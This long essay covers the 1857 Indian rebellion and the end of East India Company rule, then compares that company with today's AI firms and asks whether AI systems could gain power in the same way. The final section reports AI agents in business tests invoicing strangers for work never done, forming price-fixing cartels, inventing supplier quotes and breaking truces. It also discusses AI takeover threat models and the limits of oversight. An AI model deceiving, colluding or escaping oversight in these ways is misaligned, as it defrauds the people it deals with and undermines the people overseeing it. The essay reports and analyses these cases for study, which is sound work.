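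## What did the rebellion of 1857 show about the Company's power?

The rebellion of 1857 showed that the Company could rule northern India only while enough Indians were willing to serve it. Within about two months it lost most of its largest army and control of much of the Ganges plain. It recovered because soldiers and rulers elsewhere in India stayed on its side, but the British government then took India away from the Company.

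### Grievances in the Bengal army

In 1857 Indian soldiers in India outnumbered European soldiers by just over five to one, or closer to seven to one if more of the local forces are counted. The Bengal army was the largest of the Company's three armies and the least mixed. Most of its infantry still came from high-caste farming families in Awadh and Bihar, so news of a grievance passed quickly between regiments through relatives and neighbours.

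A sepoy's basic pay was 7 rupees a month, only one rupee more than in the 1750s. According to *The mutiny that had nothing to do with pigs' fat*, Chenevix Trench's review of a book by the historian Saul David, by the 1850s this was worth less than the wages of an officer's private servant. Sepoys also lost money through conquest, because the Company stopped paying them batta, an extra allowance, for serving in the Punjab and Awadh once it had annexed those regions. Promotion went by seniority, so many men became officers only when they were too old to be much use.

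In 1856 the government also ruled that new recruits to the Bengal army must agree to serve overseas, as Madras and Bombay soldiers already did. Serving sepoys were exempt, but they feared that the rule would soon apply to them and keep their sons out of the army.

The annexation of Awadh hurt the families of many sepoys. Joshi, in *1857; or, Can the Indian 'Mutiny' Be Fixed?*, cites estimates that between 40,000 and 75,000 of the army's men came from Awadh. Once the Company governed Awadh directly, these men lost the advantage that British backing had given them in land disputes, and the Company's new tax demands fell on small landholders like their families.

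Many sepoys also believed that the government meant to convert them to Christianity. Missionaries and some evangelical officers had given them reason to wonder, and there were rumours that officials were mixing the ground bones of cows and pigs into flour. Early in 1857 another rumour spread, that the grease on the cartridges for the new Enfield rifle contained beef fat, which would defile a Hindu, and pork fat, which would defile a Muslim. Soldiers tore these paper cartridges open with their teeth before loading. The government let the men apply their own grease, and the commander-in-chief later allowed some of them to tear the paper by hand. Wagner (2017) notes in *Rumours and Rebels* that the sepoys never received any greased cartridges.

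### Religion or working conditions?

David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues that the sepoys' essential grievances were professional and that the ringleaders used the cartridges as a pretext. Many regiments kept their ranks and discipline after they mutinied. Indian officers replaced the British ones, and the regiments then offered their services to an Indian ruler. David concludes that they were looking for a better employer, as soldiers from this region had done for centuries. David also notes that the royal commission on the army, which reported in 1859, did not mention religion. However, the commission's task was to reorganise the army rather than explain the mutiny.

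Pay alone cannot have been decisive. By David's own account, a sepoy's basic pay stayed at 7 rupees until 1895, yet the army had no mutiny between the end of the rebellion and 1886. The mutineers nearly always said they were fighting for their religion.

The historian Eric Stokes, whose work David discusses, offered a better explanation. He argued that the sepoys feared religious defilement in itself less than losing the social rank that came with their caste. That rank had given their families a near monopoly of jobs in the Bengal army, and the Company was already recruiting Sikhs and demanding overseas service. A threat to caste was therefore a threat to a family's income. This would explain why later sepoys used the Enfield without complaint. It also fits the Bombay army, which recruited many men from the same region without letting them shut others out, and which mostly stayed loyal.

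### From Meerut to Gwalior

On 24 April 1857, at Meerut, north-east of Delhi, 85 of 90 cavalrymen on parade refused their cartridges. According to a review of Wagner's work in Connections, an online history forum, the men said they would accept the cartridges if every other regiment did. A court martial sentenced most of them to ten years' hard labour, and on 9 May the army put them in irons in front of the whole garrison.

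Several regiments had refused cartridges that year without attacking anyone. Pinch (2025), in *A madness ate into all the Army*, asks why Meerut was different, and looks for the answer in reports that women in the bazaar taunted the prisoners' comrades for letting them be chained. Wagner puts more weight on panic over rumours in the bazaar that blacksmiths were making 2,000 more sets of irons and that European troops were on their way. Shame and fear could easily both have contributed. On the evening of 10 May, three regiments rose, killed some of their officers and freed the prisoners.

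Most of the mutineers went to Delhi, forty miles away, where the Company had three Indian infantry regiments and no European ones. They asked the Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah II, to lead them. He was 81, lived on a British pension and had no army, but he reluctantly agreed, and the Delhi regiments joined the revolt. Over the next month, garrisons mutinied across the Ganges plain. In many places townspeople and villagers joined in, breaking open jails and burning tax offices.

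In June, rebels led by Nana Sahib, the adopted son of the last Peshwa, besieged the British at Kanpur. After three weeks he offered them safe passage, but rebels opened fire as they boarded their boats and killed most of the men. In July, as a British column approached, his followers murdered the surviving women and children, about 200 including refugees from another town. British troops under James Neill had already been burning villages and hanging people without trial, and the reprisals grew worse after Kanpur.

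A British, Sikh and Gurkha force camped outside Delhi all summer to besiege it, though the defenders often outnumbered the force. It stormed the city on 14 September and had control of it a week later. The victors looted Delhi and killed many of its inhabitants. The British later exiled the emperor to Burma.

In Lucknow, the capital of Awadh, about 1,700 defenders held the British residency. After ninety days, 350 British soldiers and 300 loyal sepoys were left. A relief force reached them in September but was too weak to bring them out, and the British did not retake the city until March 1858. In central India, the Company had kept Lakshmibai's adopted son from the throne of Jhansi, yet as late as January 1858 she wrote to the British for help against the mutineers. She fought the British when they attacked Jhansi, and was killed in June near Gwalior, which they took on the 20th. Scattered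 fighting went on into 1859.

### How many sepoys mutinied?

At least part of 54 of the Bengal army's 74 regular infantry regiments mutinied. The British disarmed most of the others before they could do so. Joshi cites an official report of 1858 that only seven regiments, with 7,796 sepoys, were still in service, though the new army later took in eleven of the old ones. David estimated what happened to the men who were not on leave when the mutiny began:

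| Force | Mutinied | Disarmed | Disbanded | Stayed loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Bengal infantry | 36,800 | 21,600 | 2,200 | 5,700 |
| Bengal irregular cavalry | 3,300 | 2,200 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Awadh Irregular Force | 8,900 | 300 | 0 | about 20 |
| Punjab Irregular Force | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12,700 |

Joshi gives the usual estimate that more than 100,000 of the Bengal army's 139,000 sepoys rebelled. That figure comes from subtracting the regiments still in service from the whole army, so it counts as rebels many men whom the British had disarmed first. In David's figures, the disarmed men made up about a third of the regular infantry. Many mutineers also went home to their villages, and David thinks about 50,000 trained soldiers fought the British.

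The two irregular forces in the table differ sharply. The Company had raised one in a kingdom it had just annexed, and the other on a frontier where Bengal sepoys had helped it conquer the Sikhs less than ten years earlier.

### Why the Company won

The Madras army had no mutinies in its 52 regiments, and the Bombay army had three in its 29. The Company therefore kept its revenue and its ports in the south and west and could send troops north from both Presidencies. Bengal proper, including Calcutta, also stayed mostly quiet.

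The Punjab was the greatest danger, because it had many Bengal sepoys and a population the Company had only recently conquered. But by David's list of stations, the Punjab and the hills near it also had 11 of the 17 European infantry regiments in the Bengal army's territory, excluding Burma. Only six were posted along the 800 miles between Calcutta and Meerut, and Kanpur had just one company of European gunners alongside four Indian regiments. This distribution left the Ganges plain open to the rebels, but it allowed officers in the Punjab to disarm the sepoys at Lahore on 13 May and most of those at Peshawar on 22 May.

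The Company then recruited about 34,000 new soldiers, many of them Sikhs and Pashtuns. The Sikhs had fought the Mughals for generations and did not want an emperor back in Delhi. Many also disliked the Bengal sepoys, who had garrisoned the Punjab since its conquest. Pay and the chance of plunder probably drew recruits too.

Most of the large Indian states, including Hyderabad, Mysore and Kashmir, did not join the revolt. Lord Canning, the governor-general, called them "breakwaters in a storm". Some Sikh princes sent troops, as did Nepal. Sindhia, the ruler of Gwalior, stayed with the British even though the Gwalior Contingent, a force in his state led by British officers, mutinied. A prince with a secure throne had little to gain from a rebellion led by soldiers, and could expect a reward if the British won.

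The telegraph gave the British an early warning. Operators outside Delhi sent news of the rising on 11 May, two days before the disarming at Lahore. But *Connections* points out that the rebels soon cut nearly all the lines in the affected area, and that the British could not repair them until early 1858. Historians have sometimes credited the telegraph with a larger role than this.

Most reinforcements from Britain took months to arrive and came too late to help retake Delhi. Troops already in India recaptured the city with the help of new Punjabi recruits. The reinforcements mattered more in the long campaigns that followed. The number of royal regiments in India rose from 27 to 76, and by 1859 the country had 98,000 European soldiers, more than twice as many as before the mutiny.

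The rebels had no common commander. Bakht Khan, an experienced artillery officer from the Bengal army, took charge at Delhi but had to contend with the emperor's quarrelling sons. Other regiments fought for Nana Sahib at Kanpur or for the deposed royal family at Lucknow. The rebels also lacked a regular income. Once they had spent the money in a captured treasury, they needed taxes to replace it, and these were harder to collect because crowds had burned the tax records. The same crowds often destroyed moneylenders' account books, which gave the moneylenders good reason to prefer the Company.

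The rebellion showed that the Company depended on Indian soldiers as completely as its critics supposed, and could not have held Lucknow or retaken Delhi without them. But the soldiers who rebelled came mostly from one region and one of the Company's armies, and it could hire others to fight them. If the Punjab had risen as well, the Company might have lost northern India for years. John Lawrence, the Punjab's chief commissioner, was so short of troops that he proposed giving Peshawar to the ruler of Afghanistan, but Canning, the governor-general, refused.

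### How many people died?

About 6,000 British soldiers and civilians were killed by rebels or died of disease. One common estimate puts Indian deaths at 800,000 or more, including deaths from the famine and disease that followed the fighting. It comes from comparing unreliable population figures from before 1857 with the first census of India, which began in 1871. A small error in the earlier figures could change the estimate by hundreds of thousands, and the census also came after later famines. Indian deaths were certainly many times higher than British deaths, but nobody has a reliable total.

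### Mutiny, peasant revolt or war of independence?

Most British people at the time called the rebellion a mutiny, though Benjamin Disraeli told the Commons in July 1857 that it was a national revolt. The Indian nationalist V. D. Savarkar called it a war of independence in a 1909 book. R. C. Majumdar, writing in newly independent India, rejected that view and saw the revolt as the "dying groans of an obsolete aristocracy".

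Stokes shifted the debate to the countryside. He saw the sepoy as a peasant in uniform, and thought that landowners who had lost out under British taxation often led the civilian revolt. Rudrangshu Mukherjee, who studied Awadh, objected that landlords who had gained from the British settlement rebelled too, and found that peasants often acted without waiting for their landlords. In his view, the annexation of Awadh had broken a system of mutual obligations between rulers, landlords and peasants, and people in all three groups wanted to restore it.

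Mukherjee's evidence makes it hard to explain the revolt in Awadh by financial loss alone, but it applies less to other districts. In Bijnor, for instance, Pathans and Rajputs fought each other after the British left, and the future of British rule was not their main concern.

David argues that the civilian rebellion would almost certainly not have happened without the mutiny. The order of events supports him, since civilians generally rose after the local garrison had mutinied and British authority had collapsed. But their revolt was more than a side effect of the mutiny, since in Awadh it lasted long after the rebel regiments had lost Lucknow. The term "war of independence" fits the many rebels who wanted to drive the British out. It fits India as a whole less well, because most of the country took no part and many Indians fought on the British side.

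### The Crown takes over

The Government of India Act, which Queen Victoria approved on 2 August 1858, transferred the Company's territories, revenues and armies to the Crown. The secretary of state for India, a cabinet minister advised by a council that included former directors, replaced the Court of Directors and the Board of Control. Little changed at first for most Indian taxpayers, since Canning still headed the government in Calcutta and the same officials collected the same taxes. Parliament could end the Company's rule by statute because the Company's legal powers had always come from London, and its officers in India were British subjects who accepted the new arrangement.

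The army changed much more. A commission under Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war, recommended a permanent force of 80,000 Europeans, with no more than two Indian soldiers for each European in Bengal and three in Madras and Bombay. The overall ratio of Indian to European soldiers remained about two to one until 1914. The government put nearly all the artillery in European hands and stationed European troops at every major base.

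It also set out to stop regiments from joining together in mutiny as they had in 1857. Charles Wood, the secretary of state, wanted each regiment to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into" a neighbouring one that mutinied. The Bengal army turned to Punjabis, Gurkhas and other groups for recruits, and by 1893 only nine of its 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus. Other reforms gave merit more weight in promotion and gave Indian officers more responsibility and often better pay. The British had concluded that they still needed Indian soldiers but should never again depend so heavily on one group of them.

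The Company survived for another sixteen years with almost nothing to do. In 1833 Parliament had guaranteed its shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, paid from Indian revenue, and reserved the right to buy them out from 1874 at £200 for every £100 of stock. Indian taxpayers therefore kept paying the dividend after the Company had stopped governing them. Parliament arranged the buyout in 1873, and the Company was dissolved on 1 June 1874.

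## Are today's AI companies like the East India Company?

Today's AI companies lack the armies, taxing powers and territory that made the East India Company a government. But one important similarity is that governments have begun to rely on them for things that are hard to replace, including some used in war. Most writers who make the comparison claim much more than this.

### Choke points, drift and promises

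William Dalrymple makes the broadest case for the comparison in a New York Times essay of August 2026, which DT Next reprinted. He argues that technology firms now control choke points, as the old trading companies did. SpaceX launches about three-quarters of everything put into orbit, and in the 1820s the Company controlled about three-quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia. He concludes that such a corporation endangers its own country and the places it exploits, but that a state can still control it if politicians have the courage. China did so in 2020, when it stopped the flotation of Ant Group, a financial firm founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start.

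The shipping figure cannot explain the conquest. By the 1820s the Company had already won most of its Indian territory and lost its monopoly on trade with India. At the time of Plassey it had French and Dutch competitors in Bengal.

The political scientist Allison Stanger puts more weight on gradual change in *The AI Raj* (2025), excerpted in (Roughly) Daily. The charter of 1600 allowed the Company little beyond trade, yet by 1765 it was taxing 20 million people, and Stanger thinks few contemporaries noticed the shift. She argues that AI firms are now taking on public functions "by default", with each gain in efficiency justifying the next transfer of authority. Her main example is DOGE, Elon Musk's office for cutting government waste, which gained access to federal payment systems in 2025. She concludes that democracies must regain control of critical infrastructure or risk permanent subordination.

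Stanger seems to be right about the charter, and Dalrymple seems wrong to say that it authorised war from the start. But the Company gained control of Bengal's taxes within a year of winning the Battle of Buxar, not by gradual drift, and plenty of people noticed, including Adam Smith. DOGE is also an awkward example, because the president gave Musk his authority there. It is a clearer case of a state lending its powers to a businessman than of a firm taking them.

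*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, is mainly about international law. Chesterman thinks the most important divide over AI may be between public and private power. By 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. International bodies deal with states, so the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI could only encourage companies to obey the law. Users have an interest in restraining the firms, but the firms hold the leverage and have little interest in restraining themselves.

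Chesterman writes that the firms' power rivals the Company's in the early nineteenth century, when it "controlled half of global trade". That figure is surely much too high, since even three-quarters of the shipping between Europe and Asia would have been far less than half of world trade. He concedes that the firms may lack the Company's economic and military strength, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

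The historian Joshua Ehrlich draws a more hopeful lesson in *CASI Deep Dive*, an interview with Rohan Venkat. From the 1770s the Company presented itself as a patron of knowledge. Warren Hastings supported Hindu and Muslim scholars and founded a madrasa in Calcutta, partly to win over critics who doubted that a trading company was fit to govern. Ehrlich thinks technology firms that take on science and education need legitimacy in a similar way, though he would not call the Company the Google of its day. He found that the Company's critics did better when they held it to its promises than when they denied it could keep them, and he suggests that people should expect more of companies today.

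This probably works better for schools and research than for war. Parliament declared in 1784 that conquest was against the nation's wishes, but the Company made its largest gains after that. Firms can also withdraw their promises. By Dalrymple's account, OpenAI has dropped its ban on military work, and Google has dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

### Did the Company win India without war?

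Some versions of the comparison leave out the Company's wars. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* states that the Company governed India "not through military conquests" but because local leaders came to depend on its commercial and political networks. It warns that poorer countries could come to depend on American and Chinese cloud and AI firms in the same way.

The record does not support this account of India. The Company fought for Bengal, fought Mysore and the Marathas repeatedly, and took Sind and the Punjab by force. Dependence mattered in Awadh and Hyderabad, but their rulers depended on the Company's soldiers far more than on its trade. On this evidence, a country whose citizens use foreign apps is in less danger than one whose army cannot operate without a foreign supplier.

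The historian Quinn Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, doubts that calling technology firms empires explains much. States can still block digital services or force providers to comply. He adds that real empires delegated much of their work and ruled through local intermediaries, which matches the Company's reliance on bankers, ministers and sepoys. He also notes that more than half of Americans have money in the stock market, directly or through pensions and funds, so many users profit from the firms that collect their data. Few of the people the Company taxed are likely to have owned its stock.

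### Powers compared

| Power | The Company | Today's AI and technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| Army | About 155,000 soldiers in 1805 | None, but armed forces use their satellites, software and AI models |
| Taxes | Bengal's land tax from 1765 | None |
| Courts | Civil and criminal courts | Rules and appeals on their own platforms |
| Monopoly | Sole legal right to British trade with India until 1813 | No legal monopoly, but very large shares of some markets |
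| Legislature | 103 members of the Commons with East India ties in 1806 | Lobbyists and election spending |

The most important difference is probably that the Company could collect taxes. Once it had Bengal's revenue, it could pay an army whether or not anyone bought its goods. An AI firm has to keep its customers or find investors who will cover its losses. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, counters that users cannot really leave, because they cannot take the history they have built up with one firm's system to a rival. That makes leaving harder, but a customer who stops paying loses a service, whereas a zamindar (landholder) who paid the Company late could lose his estate.

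Facebook's Oversight Board is the nearest thing today's AI companies have to a private court. Facebook set it up in 2020 to review the company's decisions about what people could post. Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. The East India Company also partly created its own courts, but they could take a man's land and bind people who had never agreed to deal with the Company.

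In June 2025, the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. Dalrymple compares them with the Company men who bought seats in Parliament. The commissions could equally be a sign of the army's authority over the executives, since reserve officers take orders.

### Market value and national output

Dalrymple compares the market value of Nvidia, an AI chipmaker worth over $5 trillion, with what Germany produces in a year. The two figures measure different things, because a company's market value is the price of all its shares, which depends on the profits investors expect for decades to come.

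Investors value a hypothetical firm at $3 trillion, 30 times its annual profit of $100 billion. A country with an output of $3 trillion produces that much every year. If its government collects a third of that in taxes, it has $1 trillion a year to spend, ten times the firm's profit.

Market value was also a poor guide to the Company's power. The Company already ruled Bengal in 1769, but even at that year's peak share price, its £3.2 million of stock was worth about £9 million, less than two and a half years of the province's gross tax collections.

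Yearly spending is a fairer measure. Dalrymple puts the Company's spending in Britain in the late eighteenth century at about £8.5 million a year, a quarter of what the British government spent. Stanger cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend a combined $700 billion on new infrastructure in 2026, roughly a tenth of US federal spending, which is around $7 trillion a year. The technology firms are enormous by this measure, but none is as large relative to its home government as the Company was.

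### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest recent test of strength between an AI firm and a state began when the Pentagon asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to allow their use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) describes months of messages between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon official, Emil Michael.

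Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the official record behind these actions "slim".

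Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked the wider bans. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

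On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

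The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may refuse the military's business, but should not become embedded in its systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The East India Company had a similar veto in Hyderabad, where the treaty of 1798 limited the use of the Company's troops and kept the Nizam from replacing them. Unlike the Nizam, the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. It had given Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each.

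Dalrymple concludes that the American state "retains the whip hand" when it chooses to use it. That seems right for a single firm. Anthropic could only ask other parts of the same state for help, whereas in 1780 the Company's council in Calcutta sent sepoys to arrest the officers of a royal court. But the Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. It would be in a much weaker position if all its suppliers insisted on the same limits, or if only one of them could do the work.

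### The models withdrawn in June

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners instead. Stanger acknowledges that this may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made the decision without public deliberation.

The government soon made a similar decision itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, after the company and the administration settled their dispute. A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now licenses advanced models in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

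In a passage reproduced in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, Stanger had argued that firms can change software overnight while official oversight takes months. The June order came faster than London could have acted against Richard Wellesley, because letters took half a year to travel between London and his wars in India.

The firms still have some say over the rules. Stanger reports that the executive order set up a voluntary framework under which firms give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. In August, officials privately showed the framework's details to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The officials do not plan to publish those details.

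### Political money

The firms also gain influence in a more familiar way, by spending money on politics. Dalrymple reports that the biggest technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and that Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* cites an investigation of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums to influence voters. It found that super PACs backed by donors from crypto, AI and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had together spent more than $180 million on the 2026 midterm elections by the summer. That total does not separate out the money from AI firms.

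Talking Points Memo compares this money with the fortunes of the nabobs, who had cash when most of the nobility's wealth was tied up in land. The Company's men went further, since many of them sat in the Commons and voted on its business. Dalrymple exaggerates when he writes that around one in 20 members of Parliament sat on its board, because the board had only 24 directors and the Commons had more than 550 members.

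It is hard to tell what the recent spending has bought. Dalrymple links it to an order curbing state regulation of AI and to tariff exemptions, but the administration may have wanted these policies anyway. The industry's money also did not prevent the actions against Anthropic, but those actions affected one firm, so they are weak evidence about what the industry can get when its members want the same thing.

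### Governments abroad

The East India Company took over Indian states, which had no vote in Parliament and no power to change its charter, but it never took over Britain. The US government's disputes with American AI companies are therefore better evidence of whether a home government can control a company than of what the company might do abroad.

A foreign government has fewer options. It may depend on an American firm that answers to American law, and it could lose a service because of a decision by either Washington or the firm. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Stanger's. It argues that technology giants are becoming instruments of state power, as the Company was for the Crown, and gives Nvidia as an example. The Company sometimes served British policy and sometimes caused wars that London did not want, and the people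 it ruled had little control in either case.

Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, most closely resembles an Indian ally's reliance on the Company. After Russian strikes destroyed its ground networks in 2022, Ukraine used Starlink to control drones, correct artillery fire and keep its front lines in contact. That year Musk declined to provide coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea because he feared escalation, which reportedly stopped a Ukrainian naval drone attack. Similarly, when the Marathas attacked the Company's ally, the Nizam of Hyderabad, in 1795, the Company decided to stay out of the war.

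## Could profit-seeking AI systems gain power as the Company did?

The East India Company can also be compared with an AI system itself, rather than the firm that built it. Such a system would start with a commercial job, gain money and influence by doing it, and end up with powers that normally belong to a government. Nothing like this has happened so far. In 2025 and 2026, researchers told AI agents (models that can act on their own through tools such as email and a bank account) to make money. Many of the agents lied or formed cartels, but in trials with real money they mostly lost money.

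### Drift, division and conquest

One argument for the comparison is that AI systems could gain power gradually. Firms and governments might bring them in to run logistics, trade or finance, and slowly let them manage the information, money and enforcement that a society depends on. The systems would then have practical control, and would use it to pursue whatever goal they really had, without anyone staging a coup. The Company won Bengal through a coup and a war, so Awadh and Hyderabad are closer precedents. Their rulers gave up their independence one treaty at a time.

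Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, worries more that AIs will play people off against each other, as the Company did with "different provinces in India", in remarks transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*. This is closer to the history, since Hastings made separate deals with the members of the 1780 coalition.

Patel also mentions the conquistadors, the Spanish adventurers who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with very small forces. Some people who expect an AI takeover conclude from the conquistadors' success that a small group with a modest lead in technology, and more skill or experience in diplomacy, can defeat a society thousands of times its size. If so, an AI would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined. One objection is that European diseases did much of the damage in the Americas. India is a useful case because the Company had no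 such help there.

Discussions of AI takeover sometimes add Clive to the list of conquistadors, but they get two parts of his story wrong. His instructions from Madras allowed for backing a rival nawab, whereas these accounts say the Company sent him to set up a modest trading post and told him to stay out of local politics. The Company also won the right to tax Bengal eight years after Plassey, not at the battle itself. That gap makes the conquest look much less like one man's brilliant stroke, because Bengal's rulers had time to respond, and Mir Qasim used it to build a European-style army.

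### A lawful foothold

The Company first settled in Bengal with Mughal permission. It held tax-collecting rights over three towns and an exemption from customs duties long before it could have taken either by force. AI systems are not legal persons, so the closest they could come to holding such rights is to have a person or firm hold property and sign contracts for them.

Such arrangements already exist. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, then set up the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating.

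This kind of foothold is easy to get and to lose, since whoever holds the lease can presumably close the café. Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab of Bengal, had more trouble removing the Company. He captured Calcutta in June 1756 but lost it within seven months, because the Company had ships and soldiers at Madras that he could not reach. An AI system would be in a similar position only if copies of it were running on computers that its owner did not control.

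### Local recruits

An AI system could also hire people. Mona advertised for staff on LinkedIn, and the café's baristas take its instructions through a workplace messaging service. They seem willing to work for an AI employer, much as north Indian peasants were for a foreign one that paid on time. However, Mona was spending Andon Labs' money, and working in a café is very different from serving as a soldier.

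The Company also recruited allies, such as Mir Jafar and the bankers who backed him. They joined it for their own reasons and brought most of the nawab's army with them. Similarly, a political faction or government might rely on AI advice to beat its rivals. People would still give the orders and do the fighting, but if the faction or government could no longer manage without that advice, the AI systems might end up in charge. A ruler who needed the Company's resident to get access to its troops was in much the same position.

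An AI system might not need many human recruits if it could use copies of itself, and it would not have to pay the copies pensions or field allowances. The copies might all have the same faults, though, roughly as many soldiers in the Company's Bengal army shared the same grievances when they mutinied in 1857.

### Paying its own way

After 1765 the Company could pay soldiers from Indian taxes. To be independent in the same way, an AI system would have to earn at least the cost of the computers it runs on. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulated vending-machine business partly to test whether models can acquire capital, which they would need in many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers. In that first version, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini usually made a profit. But every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery schedule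 or forgetting an order, and rarely recovered.

Newer models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It must find suppliers by email, some of whom try to cheat it. The top model on the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged a final balance of $15,515 over five runs, about 31 times its starting balance. The top score has been rising by roughly $800 a month.

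Real customers have been harder to find. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses at the end of November 2026. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains, each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and no human was allowed to help. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. All fifteen businesses lost money:

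| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which would probably make it hard to run a business.

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) had fewer rules and behaved worse. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and most had chosen to sleep more than half the time. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what they spent on real-world transactions. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done.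 Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.

Three days is very little time to build a business, so these two trials are weak evidence of what an agent could earn in a year. The longer trials have not gone well either. By mid-May, about a month after opening, Mona's café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, though some of that was for setup. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that a shop run by another agent was losing money fast in September.

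Even a profitable AI business would lack the compulsory income that made the Company independent. Qwen's invoices were demands for money with nothing in return, but Qwen had no equivalent of the sepoys, the Indian soldiers the Company could use to force people to pay.

### Divided rivals

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version of its test, in which several models sell from machines in the same place. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

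TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices. It once recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, came closer to the Company's methods. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it planned to turn a competitor into its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Subsidiary alliances worked similarly, since the ruler depended on the Company for his defence and the Company could raise the price. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

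These schemes were not reliably profitable. Fable 5 finished behind both of its opponents, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in the competitive test. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* quotes Andon Labs as calling GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and says that GPT-5.5 won its round simply by charging less. The simulation may also exaggerate how badly the models would behave elsewhere, because Fable 5 sometimes reasoned that its customers were not real. However, Fable 5 proposed price-fixing after calling it wrong "even in a simulation".

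The tests are weak evidence for Patel's fear, because the models were mostly deceiving each other, and for now they look more like the Indian princes than like the Company. People have also outwitted AIs, as when Wall Street Journal reporters talked an earlier AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. The danger would be greater if many copies of one model worked together while the people they dealt with remained divided. The Company's three Presidencies often undermined one another, and copies of one model might be better at keeping to a common plan.

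### Owners who cannot supervise

The directors in London got their news about six months late. The owner of an AI system can read its records immediately, but there may be far too many to read. In one run of Vending-Bench 2, a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reading 60 million tokens at a normal speed would take a person about a year and a half of full-time work.

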